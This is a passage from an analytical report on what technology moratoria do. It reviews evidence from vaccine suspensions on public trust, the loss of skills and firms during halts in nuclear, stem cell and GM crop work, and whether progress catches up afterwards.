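Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues (2022), in *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, applied the method to the same survey, comparing the 17 EU countries that suspended the vaccine with 11 European countries that did not. After 16 March, hesitancy rose by about 2.4 points in the countries that kept using the vaccine and about 9.9 points in those that suspended it. The 7.5-point difference is the simplest estimate of the suspensions' effect. It falls to 6.8 points after adjusting for age, gender and education, and to about 5 after also adjusting for trust in institutions. The last adjustment may remove part of the effect, since a pause could make people hesitant partly by lowering their trust.

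Agosti's team also looked directly at trust in governments, the EU, drug companies and health systems. Trust had been falling for weeks and reached its lowest point a few days before the main wave of suspensions, then levelled off or recovered slightly. This timing is evidence against the idea that the suspensions themselves destroyed trust, although the team states later in the same paper that trust in governments and drug companies fell faster after the suspensions.

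Whether people take vaccines matters more than what they say about them. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared vaccination records from 19 countries that paused the vaccine and 9 that did not, from January to early May 2021. They estimate that the pause reduced the share of adults with a first dose of any Covid-19 vaccine by 0.5 percentage points and the share with two doses by 1.5 percentage points. Neither estimate was statistically significant.

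This does not prove that the pause had no effect on uptake. The published statistics imply a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way for first doses, so a real loss of 4 points could easily have gone undetected. Vaccines were also scarce that spring, so someone else was usually waiting for any dose that was declined, and a modest rise in refusals would barely have changed the totals. Jain and Lorgelly adjusted for the number of doses each country received, but that number doesn't show how many people were waiting. They also excluded Denmark and Norway, which never resumed using the vaccine, so their result applies only to pauses that ended.

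The clearest loss of confidence was in AstraZeneca's own vaccine. *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public’s vaccination intentions* (de Vries, Claassen and colleagues, 2022) compares surveys from the Netherlands taken shortly before and just after the suspension, with 2,628 responses. Willingness to have a Covid-19 vaccine did not change significantly, but trust in the government's vaccination campaign fell by 0.2 on a five-point scale. Willingness to take AstraZeneca's vaccine was 0.7 points lower than willingness to be vaccinated in general, though this is not a before-and-after comparison, and some of the gap may have existed before the suspension. In Italy, people switched to the Pfizer vaccine, according to a study that Carrieri and colleagues cite.

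### The Johnson & Johnson pause

On 13 April 2021 the US government paused the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine after six reports of a rare type of blood clot. It lifted the pause ten days later. Salmon, Schuh and colleagues were already running a large internet survey on vaccination and added a second one about the pause (*Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, 2022). Together the surveys reached about 56,000 unvaccinated adults.

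Among unvaccinated people, the share who were hesitant rose by 0.7 points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then stopped rising. The increase may have come from willing people getting vaccinated and leaving the group, rather than from falling confidence. Between the first period and the last, the unvaccinated share of everyone surveyed fell from 68 to 61 per cent. If everyone who left had been willing and nobody had changed their mind, hesitancy among those who remained would have risen from 62 to about 69 per cent, compared with the actual figure of about 66 per cent.

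This explanation does not fit as well with the survey's results for Latino, Asian and Native American respondents. Their hesitancy had been falling, but it began to rise during the pause and then levelled off.

Salmon's team also described the clotting problem to respondents and asked how it affected their trust in the system for monitoring vaccine safety. A third said it increased their trust, 40 per cent said it made no difference, and the remaining quarter said it lowered their trust. Answers depended heavily on whether people trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency.

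| Response to information about the pause | People who trusted the CDC | People who did not |
|---|---|---|
| More trust in the safety system | 46.6% | 19.1% |
| Less trust in the safety system | 13.3% | 51.6% |
| More willing to take a different Covid-19 vaccine | 44.4% | 12.7% |
| Less willing to take a different Covid-19 vaccine | 22.4% | 63.8% |

Both predictions were right for different groups of people. Among those who trusted the CDC beforehand, gains in trust outnumbered losses by 33.3 percentage points, and among those who did not, losses outnumbered gains by 32.5 points. If a share *q* of the public trusts the agency beforehand, gains minus losses equal 33.3*q* − 32.5(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is above about 49 per cent. Announcing a pause could therefore raise trust in more people than it lowers if most people already trust the agency, while the same announcement from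 a widely distrusted agency would have the opposite effect. This calculation counts how many people changed, not how much, and relies on their own reports.

People are not very good at giving such accounts, and the wording of the question matters. In Salmon's survey, 43 per cent of unvaccinated people said the information made them less willing to take the Pfizer or Moderna vaccines. In *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, Mishra and Dexter (2024) asked 557 unvaccinated adults a counterfactual question, a format they consider less likely to exaggerate shifts in opinion. Nearly half said the pause had reduced their confidence in the safety of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, but about three quarters reported no change in their intention to take the Pfizer or Moderna vaccines.

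Mishra and Dexter also faulted the CDC's web page for referring to a small number of clot reports without giving the figure, which was six. When they asked people to guess it, 69 per cent of one group and 47 per cent of another guessed 100 or more.

### Japan's HPV vaccine

Japan began subsidising the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine for girls in 2010 and added it to the routine national programme in April 2013. HPV causes most cervical cancers, and vaccination before infection prevents many of them. Within months, the media were reporting serious symptoms in some vaccinated girls. In June, the health ministry suspended its active recommendation of the vaccine, calling the suspension temporary. The ministry did not decide to end it until November 2021, and the recommendation returned in April 2022.

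This was legally much milder than the European pauses. Girls could still get the vaccine through the national programme if they asked for it (Wilson, Paterson and colleagues, *HPV Vaccination in Japan*), but hardly any did. *Human Papillomavirus Vaccination by Birth Fiscal Year in Japan* (Yagi, Ueda and colleagues, 2024) calculates how many girls in each birth cohort had received at least one dose by March 2023.

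| Born in fiscal years | Situation when they reached the age for vaccination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–1999 | Subsidised vaccine, with official support | 71.96% |
| 2000–2003 | Recommendation suspended | 4.62% |
| 2004–2009 | Individual letters with information, from 2020 | 16.16% |
| 2010 | Recommendation resumed | 2.83% in the first year |

Among girls born in 2002, vaccination coverage was 0.84 per cent. The youngest groups still had time to be vaccinated, so their coverage will rise. Yagi's team projected that if girls continued to be vaccinated at the fiscal 2022 rate, coverage in the cohorts that became eligible after the suspension would level off at about 43 per cent by fiscal 2028, compared with the World Health Organization's target of 90 per cent.

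The projection may be too pessimistic. Demand surged in the summer of 2024 as a deadline for free catch-up doses approached. Supplies ran short, and the government gave women who had started the course an extra year to finish it. But a rush before a deadline is weak evidence that vaccination rates among younger girls will stay higher.

The health consequences will take decades to appear. *Potential for cervical cancer incidence and death resulting from Japan's current policy* cites a model by Simms and colleagues, which predicts that the loss of HPV vaccination between 2013 and 2019 will lead to 24,600 to 27,300 additional cervical cancers and 5,000 to 5,700 additional deaths over the lifetimes of women born from 1994 to 2007. The comparison assumes coverage would otherwise have stayed at around 70 per cent. Catch-up vaccination will reduce these numbers but probably cannot prevent every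 case, according to *Can Catch-Up Vaccinations Fill the Void Left by Suspension*, because many of the women reached adulthood unvaccinated. Doctors have already found more infections with the two most dangerous types of HPV among women aged 20 and 21.

Most of this predicted harm comes from the delay itself, through doses that girls missed during the suspension. The after-effect is the shortfall in coverage that continued after the recommendation returned. If the projection of 43 per cent is right, and coverage would otherwise have stayed at 72 per cent, that shortfall is 29 percentage points in each new cohort.

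This shortfall seems to reflect lasting damage to trust in the HPV vaccine more than in vaccines generally. Japan's confidence in vaccines is the lowest in the world, according to *A Review of Parental Vaccine Hesitancy for Human Papillomavirus in Japan*, and this may have made the HPV programme fragile. But the public had accepted the HPV vaccine readily before 2013, and Japan later reached one of the highest rates of Covid-19 vaccination among developed countries.

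### Two months in 1975

An older Japanese suspension was much shorter but still did lasting damage. In the winter of 1974–75, two infants died soon after receiving a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). The government suspended the vaccine in February 1975 and brought it back in April, but recommended starting at age two instead of in early infancy. Pertussis vaccination of infants fell from about 80 per cent in 1974 to about 10 per cent in 1976. Whooping cough rose from around 400 recorded cases and no deaths in 1974 to about 13,000 cases and 41 deaths in 1979. Vaccination recovered after 1981, when Japan introduced a purified vaccine with fewer side effects.

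Fear of the vaccine only partly explains the epidemic of 1979. The restriction that replaced the halt also contributed, because under it doctors did not routinely vaccinate babies, even those whose parents had complete confidence in the vaccine. A survey of trust would not have measured this effect.

### Separating the halt from the scare

Regulators suspend vaccines because something has gone wrong, so a suspension always comes with bad news. Surveys taken before and after a suspension in one country therefore measure the combined effect of the scare and the suspension on hesitancy, and can't separate the two. The Dutch survey and the European event study both have this problem.

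A country that hears the same news but keeps using the vaccine provides an estimate of *S* alone, which difference-in-differences subtracts. But people also hear about halts in other countries. If a pause raises hesitancy by 5 points at home and 3 points next door, the comparison will show an effect of only 2 points. There is some evidence that this happened in 2021. Carrieri and colleagues cite a study of eight Western countries in which hesitancy rose partly in response to suspensions abroad, and Jain and Lorgelly accept that this spillover could have hidden an effect on uptake.

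The estimate could also be too high. Governments may have been more likely to suspend the vaccine where the press was more alarmed or more patients had fallen ill. In that case, *S* was larger in those countries, and the scare caused some of the 5 to 7 points that Agosti's team attributed to the suspension. The team checked that hesitancy had been moving in parallel beforehand, but this does not rule out the problem, because the news arrived only days before the suspensions.

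Monthly records from two Japanese cities, Okayama and Kurashiki, help to separate the scare's effect on HPV vaccination from the effect of the ministry suspending its recommendation. Yagi, Ueda and colleagues (2024), in *Even though active recommendation for HPV vaccination has restarted*, counted first doses among girls who were still unvaccinated when each fiscal year began in April. By the end of May 2012, 6 per cent of them had received one. By the end of May 2013, with the scare under way but the recommendation still in force, the figure was 2.1 per cent, about a third of the previous year's. Some of the drop probably reflects a change in which ages were eligible, but the scare was clearly reducing vaccination before the ministry acted.

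After the suspension in June 2013, the programme almost stopped. The two cities gave 1,091 first doses in August 2012, the busiest month of that year, 114 in August 2013, and fewer than ten in August 2014. The scare might have deepened anyway, so the suspension may not explain all of the second fall. But other countries had frightening media reports about the same vaccine and kept recommending it. In Ireland, uptake among schoolgirls fell from nearly 90 per cent to about half between 2014 and 2016, then recovered most of the loss within a few years, after health organisations campaigned for the vaccine. A scare alone can evidently do serious harm, but Japan's fall was much deeper and lasted longer, which suggests that the suspension made it worse.

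When a government does not pause, people still learn of the danger, and they also see that officials carried on. If the danger turns out to be real, that could reduce trust more than any pause would. None of these studies measures this effect, because the regulator's verdict on 18 March also reassured people in the countries that kept using AstraZeneca's vaccine.

### Why some losses last

The four suspensions differed in several ways at once.

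| Suspension | Length | How it ended | Vaccination afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca, most of the EU, 2021 | About a week | The regulator judged that benefits outweighed risks, and use resumed within days | No detectable fall in overall uptake |
| Johnson & Johnson, United States, 2021 | 10 days | Agencies reviewed the cases and lifted the pause | Hesitancy levelled off |
| Pertussis vaccine, Japan, 1975 | 2 months | Use resumed with a higher starting age | Recovery only after a new vaccine in 1981 |
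| HPV vaccine recommendation, Japan, 2013 | Almost 9 years | The government resumed the recommendation and offered free catch-up doses | Partial recovery |

The length of a suspension may help explain a lasting loss of trust, but such a loss can also follow a short one. Larson and colleagues, cited by Yagi and colleagues, found that public concern grew the longer Japan's HPV suspension continued. Over nine years, whole school cohorts passed the usual age for the vaccine, and parents had no older daughters or neighbours' children whose experience might have reassured them. The loss of trust after the pertussis suspension also lasted, although that suspension was only two months long.

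It also seems to matter whether a pause ends with a clear verdict. The European regulator answered a narrow question within a week. In 1975 the Japanese government brought the pertussis vaccine back with a restriction that implied it was still too dangerous for babies. In the HPV case, evidence that the vaccine was safe accumulated from abroad and from two Japanese studies, and in 2015 a World Health Organization committee warned that decisions based on weak evidence could cause real harm. The suspension continued for more than six years after that warning. Nobody had committed to acting on the findings, which was also true of the Swiss research programme on GM crops.

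Countries may restrict a product even after a favourable safety review. From April 2021, 12 of the 28 countries in Jain and Lorgelly's study limited AstraZeneca's vaccine to certain ages because of blood clots. Use of the vaccine never recovered in Europe, but overall vaccination continued because people could get other vaccines. Denmark stopped using AstraZeneca's vaccine altogether, and a Danish study cited by Agosti and colleagues found no sign that the reports of clots had made people less willing to be vaccinated. The availability of other vaccines may explain the mild outcomes of 2021 just as well as the regulators' actions do. People also had an urgent reason to want protection from Covid-19, whereas cervical cancer usually appears decades after the age at which people receive the HPV vaccine.

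Lifting a halt is also different from actively restarting the programme. Local governments in Japan began sending families individual information about the HPV vaccine in fiscal 2020. In August 2021, three months before the ministry decided to restore its recommendation, the cities of Okayama and Kurashiki gave 960 first doses, up from 88 in August 2020 and 47 in August 2019. In fiscal 2022, the first full year of the restored recommendation, 14.2 per cent of unvaccinated girls had a first dose, slightly below the previous year's 15.9 per cent. The letters to families seem to have raised vaccination more than the formal change of policy did, though publicity about the coming decision may also have helped.

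The evidence on communication is weaker. The CDC could have prevented some alarm by printing the number six. Salmon and colleagues think openness about the investigation helped maintain public confidence, but they had no badly explained pause to compare it with. The mobile phone experiments suggest that more explanation can increase fear. Four cases are too few to show how much each of these factors contributes, particularly when the two mildest outcomes came from the same spring of the same pandemic.

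### Beyond vaccines

People's prior trust affects how they respond to a pause, and this is the finding most likely to apply to other technologies. Carrieri's team found it in Europe and Salmon's in the United States, with different vaccines and different questions. There is no obvious reason it should hold only for medicine, since people who cannot judge a danger themselves have to rely on their opinion of whoever announces it. A moratorium could therefore widen the gap between people who started with high trust and those who started with low trust while leaving the average unchanged, and a survey that reported only the average would not show this.

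The size and duration of the effects are much less likely to carry over to other technologies. Vaccination is a personal decision about one's own body or child, and a loss of confidence shows up within weeks as missed appointments. Nobody makes a comparable decision about a nuclear reactor or an experiment on flu viruses. Distrust of those technologies would appear in votes, protests and planning disputes, perhaps years later, when many other causes could explain it. Many people may not even notice the halt. Two thirds of the adults in Salmon's second survey had heard about the Johnson & Johnson pause, which led the news, but it is very unlikely that as many knew of the 2014 pause in funding for gain-of-function research.

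Most technology moratoria also last far longer than ten days, so the brief pauses of 2021 are a poor guide to them. Japan's HPV vaccine suspension is closer in length, and it suggests that the greatest danger is a halt that continues for years without a verdict while people get used to living without the technology. Even this comparison is loose, because the vaccine was safe and effective and Japan had a large body of evidence to prove it. For a technology whose dangers are real or still unknown, greater public caution after a halt might be reasonable, and a fall in use would not count as harm.

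None of these studies tests whether a pause changes people's trust in strangers. They also cover only halts that needed little policing, so they cannot show what happens to public trust when a government enforces a ban with surveillance, or when member states stop trusting one another, as they did in the International Whaling Commission.

Better evidence would need measurements of public trust from before a halt begins. Salmon's team had two weeks of such data only because they happened to be surveying people about vaccines when the clots became known. A government planning a moratorium could start its survey months before the halt and repeat the same questions until well after it ends.

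## What happens to skills, firms and research during a halt?

A technology may be slow to return after governments permit it again, because the people and firms that made it have moved to other work. Suppose one in ten experienced staff leaves each year and nobody hires replacements. After three years 73 per cent remain, after ten years 35 per cent, and after twenty years 12 per cent. A project that needs several different specialists can fail sooner. If it needs ten, and each has a 90 per cent chance of still being available, the chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

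Suppliers that make parts for a single industry have to close or find other customers, who may not need the same standards. Jeffrey Heninger, in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, expects investors to leave a halted field quickly and perhaps return quickly. Experienced workers leave more slowly but are harder to win back, and students who expect the halt to last more than a few years choose another field.

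All this would matter less if newcomers could learn the work from documents.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that humanity could lose some of its knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons, which most strategists assume is permanent. Anyone can copy a diagram or a set of equations, but tacit knowledge is lost if nobody passes it on. If weapons design stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, even a country that still had all the drawings would have to reinvent part of the technology.

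The fullest version of the argument is a chapter by MacKenzie and Spinardi in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). It draws on the history of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories, and the record of how the bomb spread to other countries. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that younger colleagues learned judgement by working beside older ones. Factories also relied on the designers' judgement. In the late 1980s, designers at the Livermore laboratory in California handled 150 to 200 queries a month for each weapon system, many about whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered. Some of this testimony came from people campaigning against a ban on nuclear tests, who, as MacKenzie and Spinardi admit, had a reason to stress the value of their own experience.

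The spread of the bomb is a better test because it does not depend on what designers say about themselves. Soviet scientists received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945, but copying it took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Their chief designer first asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times that number. Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. Even so, the British copy took five years, and a research establishment planned in 1944 for fewer than 400 staff had over 5,000 by 1952.

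These delays are weaker evidence than they seem, because both countries also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material, which took far more labour than designing the bomb, and British ministries were reluctant to release skilled staff. Overseas programmes also generally succeeded at their first test, which would be surprising if only Americans had the essential skills. Livermore's first two tests did fail, even though its staff could read the Los Alamos files, but they had deliberately tried a different design.

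MacKenzie and Spinardi limit their claim in three ways. Everyone now knows that a bomb is possible, which saves later designers from many doubts and dead ends. Work on civil nuclear power and conventional weapons preserves some of the relevant skills. And a group that wanted only one crude weapon might not need all the knowledge gained in the large programmes. They conclude that a lasting abolition would also need control of nuclear materials and governments that no longer wanted the weapons. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a system of materials, skills and institutions.

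This loss of skill makes a halt harder to reverse. Supporters of disarmament would welcome that, but it is a drawback if the moratorium is meant to end.

### American stem cell research

On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. These cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, and scientists obtain them by destroying an early embryo. Federal grants could pay for work on existing cell lines, but not for deriving or studying new ones. States, companies and charities could still fund any research they chose, so the limit stopped much less than a typical moratorium would. It had no end date and lasted until President Obama lifted it in March 2009.

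Many scientists wanted the newer stem cell lines because mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved ones. A laboratory that used private money to work with the newer lines had to keep that work physically separate from anything the federal government paid for. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* describes the burden of raising money for a second laboratory, equipping it and hiring new staff. Fred Gage, who studied how stem cells become brain cells, told the magazine that he was limiting his effort in the field.

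*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compared research on embryonic stem cells with research on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. The comparison was needed because other countries were gaining ground in most sciences, so simply counting American stem cell papers before and after 2001 would have been misleading. Both fields grew from 1998 breakthroughs pioneered by American scientists, both were fashionable, and few laboratories could switch between them. The economists counted the later papers that cited 16 founding papers on embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, with papers by American authors counted separately.

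This is difference-in-differences again, but with ratios instead of percentage points. Suppose that before the policy there was one American paper for every foreign one in both stem cells and RNA interference, and that afterwards there were 0.5 in stem cells and 0.85 in RNA interference. The RNA interference figure represents what would have happened in stem cells without the policy, so American stem cell output is 0.5/0.85, or 59 per cent, of what it would have been, a shortfall of 41 per cent.

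That is also the average shortfall that Furman and colleagues found for 2002 to 2007. The shortfall was 59 per cent in 2002–03 and 29 per cent in 2004–07, and by 2007 they could no longer detect a gap, even though the policy was still in force.

The fall had already reached 51 per cent in 2001, although Bush did not announce the policy until August and research usually takes six months to a year to appear in print. Furman and colleagues attribute this early drop to uncertainty after the presidential election of November 2000, when scientists expected a less friendly government. If they are right, the prospect of restrictions can drive people out of a field before any restriction exists, and the figures measure the effect of the whole political episode, not just the funding rule.

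In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They counted 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010. American scientists contributed to 34 per cent of them, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference.

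The two results can be reconciled because only 42 of the 1,847 papers came out in the first five years, when the shortfall was largest. If Americans had written 7 of those instead of an expected 14, their share for the whole period would have fallen by less than half a percentage point. A share for the whole period is therefore a poor test for an early dip. The United States probably lost several years of momentum while the field was very small, then contributed its usual share of papers once the field had grown much larger.

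Researchers at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those elsewhere had not fully recovered by 2007. Rich universities could turn to donors. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million in gifts by 2006. Working with foreign researchers also helped. American papers with overseas co-authors fell behind only in 2001.

State funding cannot have started the recovery, which had been under way for more than a year when New Jersey became the first state to fund research projects, in December 2005. But it did change where the research happened. Publication trends in the states were similar until about 2007, when output rose in the five that had begun funding research in 2005 or 2006 and fell in those that never did. The states provided $250 million in 2007, nearly three times what the federal government spent on embryonic stem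 cell research in 2008.

California was the largest funder. In November 2004 its voters approved $3 billion in bonds to create the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine. Lawsuits prevented the institute from selling the bonds until 2007, so it relied on loans. It then spent heavily, including $271 million in 2008 for laboratories at twelve institutions where scientists could work without worrying about federal rules. The state produced 30 per cent of American papers in the field. In 2020, eleven years after the federal limit ended, voters narrowly approved another $5.5 billion. The institute is therefore an after-effect of the limit, though Californians might have founded something like it anyway, since the state already had a large biotechnology industry.

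*Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argued that the policy had increased funding worldwide by provoking states, industry and philanthropists to contribute. That may be true, but the new money went mainly to places that were already strong.

Countries that restricted the science itself fared worse than the United States. Vakili and colleagues identify ten such countries, including Germany, Japan and Italy. Together they contributed to only 11 per cent of papers on embryonic stem cells, compared with 28 per cent of papers on other stem cells. American scientists could look for another funder, but new funding does little to help scientists in countries where the law forbids the experiment.

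### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Unlike most university scientists, companies can move a whole research programme to another continent. The European Union's de facto moratorium gave them a reason to do so between October 1998 and May 2004. It blocked sales of new GM products, but companies could still ask national governments for permission to run field trials. A trial is worth paying for only if the crop might one day reach the market, so companies applied for far fewer. In a 2003 review for the European Commission's research centre, Lheureux and colleagues found that applications had fallen by about three quarters since 1998. In their survey, roughly 60 per cent of companies said they had cancelled GM research projects during the previous four years.

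Some firms moved GM crop work out of Europe. Syngenta, a Swiss agricultural company, announced in 2004 that it would move its GM crop research from England to North Carolina. BASF, the German chemical company, moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the same state in 2012, cut about 140 jobs in Europe and stopped developing GM crops intended only for European farmers.

The moratorium is hard to blame for all of this. Supermarkets had begun removing GM ingredients in the late 1990s because customers disliked them, and the same hostility had led governments to block approvals. BASF left eight years after approvals resumed, so it was probably reacting to how Europe treated GM crops after the moratorium. A company deciding where to put a laboratory considers the next twenty years, so formally ending a halt does little to attract companies that expect further obstruction.

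Canada and Argentina had joined the American complaint to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 the panel found that the EU had unduly delayed its handling of 24 of the 27 products examined, and that bans in six member states were not based on proper risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe. The EU settled with Canada in 2009 and with Argentina in 2010.

By the time of the ruling, the EU was approving products again under stricter rules on assessment, labelling and tracing. It has since allowed imports of dozens of GM crops, including soya, mostly for animal feed. European farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, and they grow it chiefly in Spain. BASF won approval for a GM potato in 2010 but abandoned it two years later. In 2015 the EU allowed governments to ban cultivation without citing a risk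 to health or the environment, and more than half of them did so. European farmers were still under something close to a moratorium on growing GM crops.

The law that the EU completed in June 2026 loosens the rules for plants made by targeted mutagenesis, which changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, or by cisgenesis, which adds genes only from plants that could interbreed with it. The law entered into force on 16 July 2026, but the old GM rules govern these plants until it applies on 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. It divides the plants into two categories. Category 1 plants count as equivalent to conventionally bred ones and, after a check, are exempt from the GM legislation (*Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*). Governments may still ban the cultivation of category 2 plants, and organic farmers may not use plants from either category (ISAAA's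 *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*).

Meunier (2026), writing for the French campaign site Inf'OGM, objects that the law will let these plants reach the market with no risk assessment and no label except on seed. This is truer of category 1 plants than of category 2 plants. Crops with genes from unrelated species, which the original moratorium covered, stay under the old rules.

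### Nuclear construction after a long gap

Between 1978, when work began on the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina, and 2013, when it began on Vogtle 3 in Georgia, American builders started no reactor that they went on to complete, according to AI Impacts. High costs, weak demand and strict regulation caused this gap, not a national moratorium. France stopped building in the 1990s because it had enough reactors. But welders and pump makers without orders lose practice whatever the reason, so these gaps can show what a long halt might do.

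Both regions restarted with new reactor designs, the American AP1000 and the European EPR. China is a useful comparison because it built the same two models at about the same time with an industry that had never stopped.

| Reactor | Design | Country's previous construction start | Building began | Planned start-up | Connected to the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | EPR | 1975 | 2005 | 2009 | 2022 |
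| Flamanville 3, France | EPR | 1991 | 2007 | 2012 | 2024 |
| Taishan 1, China | EPR | Building continuously | 2009 | 2013 | 2018 |
| Vogtle 3, United States | AP1000 | 1978 | 2013 | 2016 | 2023 |
| Sanmen 1, China | AP1000 | Building continuously | 2009 | 2013 | 2018 |

The western projects also went far over budget. Flamanville was supposed to cost €3.3 billion and reached about €13.2 billion, excluding financing costs. Olkiluoto went from about €3 billion to about €11 billion, and the two new reactors at Vogtle from about $14 billion to about $35 billion.

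Comparison with Chinese projects suggests an upper limit on how much of the delay came from lost skill. China's EPR was nearly five years late even though its builders were in practice, so the design alone could account for a delay of that size. Flamanville was about twelve years late, which leaves seven or eight years for everything that differed between France and China, including skills, management and regulation. For the AP1000, the difference is only about a year, because Vogtle 3 took ten years from first concrete to grid connection and Sanmen 1 took nine. These limits are rough because the later projects could learn from the earlier ones, and because Chinese labour costs and safety oversight differ from western ones for reasons unrelated to a gap in building.

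Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker Peugeot, investigated Flamanville for the French government in 2019. He named a general loss of skills among the causes, along with an unrealistic first estimate, poor project management, changing regulations and a design that was far from finished when building began. That same year, the French nuclear regulator told the owner, EDF, to repair eight faulty welds in very hard-to-reach places. EDF put the extra cost at €1.5 billion, about 15 per cent of the total overrun, and the work delayed the project by roughly three years. The problem arose partly because welders were out of practice and partly because EDF's management had not properly passed on its stricter standard to the firms doing the work.

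At Vogtle, engineers were still completing the design during construction, a new rule on aircraft impacts had forced changes to the outer building, a factory in Louisiana delivered defective modules, and the main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. The gap in orders may have made these problems worse, since a factory with steady orders might have fixed its modules sooner.

American costs had also risen steeply long before the gap, while crews were still moving from one plant to the next. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that more than half the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervision. It also found that workers on recent projects were as little as one-thirteenth as productive as the industry had expected. Inexperience could explain that, but so could time spent waiting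 for drawings or parts.

Watts Bar 2, a reactor in Tennessee, ran over budget after a long halt even though its design was old. Its owner began building it in 1973, stopped in 1985, and resumed in 2007. It opened in 2016, about four years late, and cost $4.7 billion instead of an estimated $2.5 billion. The owner had also badly underestimated the remaining work, so the 22-year break may not explain the whole overrun.

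South Korean firms, which had kept building at home, provide the best evidence that experience matters. They built four reactors in the United Arab Emirates, which had no nuclear industry, and each took between eight and nine years. These reactors were also late, but by much less than the EPRs in Europe. A country that has lost its skills can apparently hire them from abroad if firms elsewhere have kept working, but a worldwide halt would remove that option.

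The pause in reactor construction probably explains a substantial part of the delays and cost overruns at Flamanville and a smaller part of those at Vogtle. It is unlikely to be the main cause at either site, because American reactors became very expensive while the industry was still busy, and the same designs also ran late in China.

### Does progress catch up after a halt?

The opposite worry about halts is overhang, a build-up of better inputs that allows a sudden leap when work resumes. It comes up mostly in arguments about AI, such as Barnett's about computing power. Heninger looked for precedents in other technologies by examining several hundred graphs. They came from the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, mostly on the cost and output of particular technologies, and from 21 case studies that AI Impacts had compiled to find sudden jumps in progress.

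He looked for a clear trend that stopped for outside reasons, such as a war or a ban, followed by rapid growth back towards the old trend, driven by inputs that had improved in the meantime. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully allowed.

Only the land speed record came close to returning to its old trend after a halt. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose sharply for two years but did not quite reach the old trend. Then progress stopped again. Heninger notes that few people spend serious money on fast cars. If more had depended on the record, somebody might have fitted a jet engine earlier, and there would have been no sudden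 rise.

Progress in optical cables fits the expected pattern even better, with a trend, a pause and a rapid return to the trend. But the pause had a technical cause, because the next generation of cables needed three separate improvements to work at once. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as physicists reached the limits of one design and invented another. Neither case is strong evidence of what happens when a government stops a technology and later allows it again.

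Alcohol in the United States seemed a more promising case, because Prohibition banned it from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general became more efficient. Heninger could not find comparable prices from before and after the ban, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

The idea that a technology will catch up with its old trend once restrictions ease looks odd when applied to nuclear power. American construction costs fell quickly in the mid-1960s, before regulation tightened. If that trend had continued, costs would have fallen about a hundredfold between 2000 and 2023 alone. Supporters of nuclear power who want lighter regulation hope for a tenfold drop, back to the prices of the 1960s, and do not expect the industry to catch up with the old trend.

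AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. A halt also ends the excitement that attracts investors and recruits to a new technology. And if the halted technology accounted for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs improve more slowly. Racing cars, by contrast, had no effect on the market for jet engines, so the engines kept improving without them.

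The several hundred graphs are useful evidence, but weaker than their number suggests, because most show technologies that nobody ever halted. Heninger does not say how many of the technologies had stopped for outside reasons. If only ten had, and none leapt forward afterwards, leaps could still follow about a quarter of halts, because at that rate there would be no leaps in ten cases about 5 per cent of the time. He accepts that overhang remains plausible and argues only that nobody should treat it as the most likely result.

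The stem cell case, which is not in his data, looks a little like catching up. American output was 40 per cent of the expected level in 2003, but by 2007 the gap was too small to detect, so output must have grown faster than research elsewhere over those four years. Americans could build on what foreign laboratories had learned in the meantime, and they had donors, collaborators and trained scientists ready. But output only returned to roughly the expected level and did not exceed it, and the federal limit was still in place.

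Rapid catch-up after a halt requires people who can use the inputs that improved in the meantime, so a halt that destroys a field's skills is less likely to end in a sudden jump in progress. Keeping teams together during a pause would protect against the slow and expensive restarts seen in nuclear construction, but it would also leave those teams better able to exploit the accumulated improvements.

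## What institutions do moratoria create or weaken?

Somebody has to decide when a moratorium ends. If a government or a group of scientists sets up a new body to do this, that body may keep operating long after the moratorium ends. An existing body can lose its members' confidence over the same decision. If the responsible body closes before deciding, the moratorium may continue.

### Recombinant DNA

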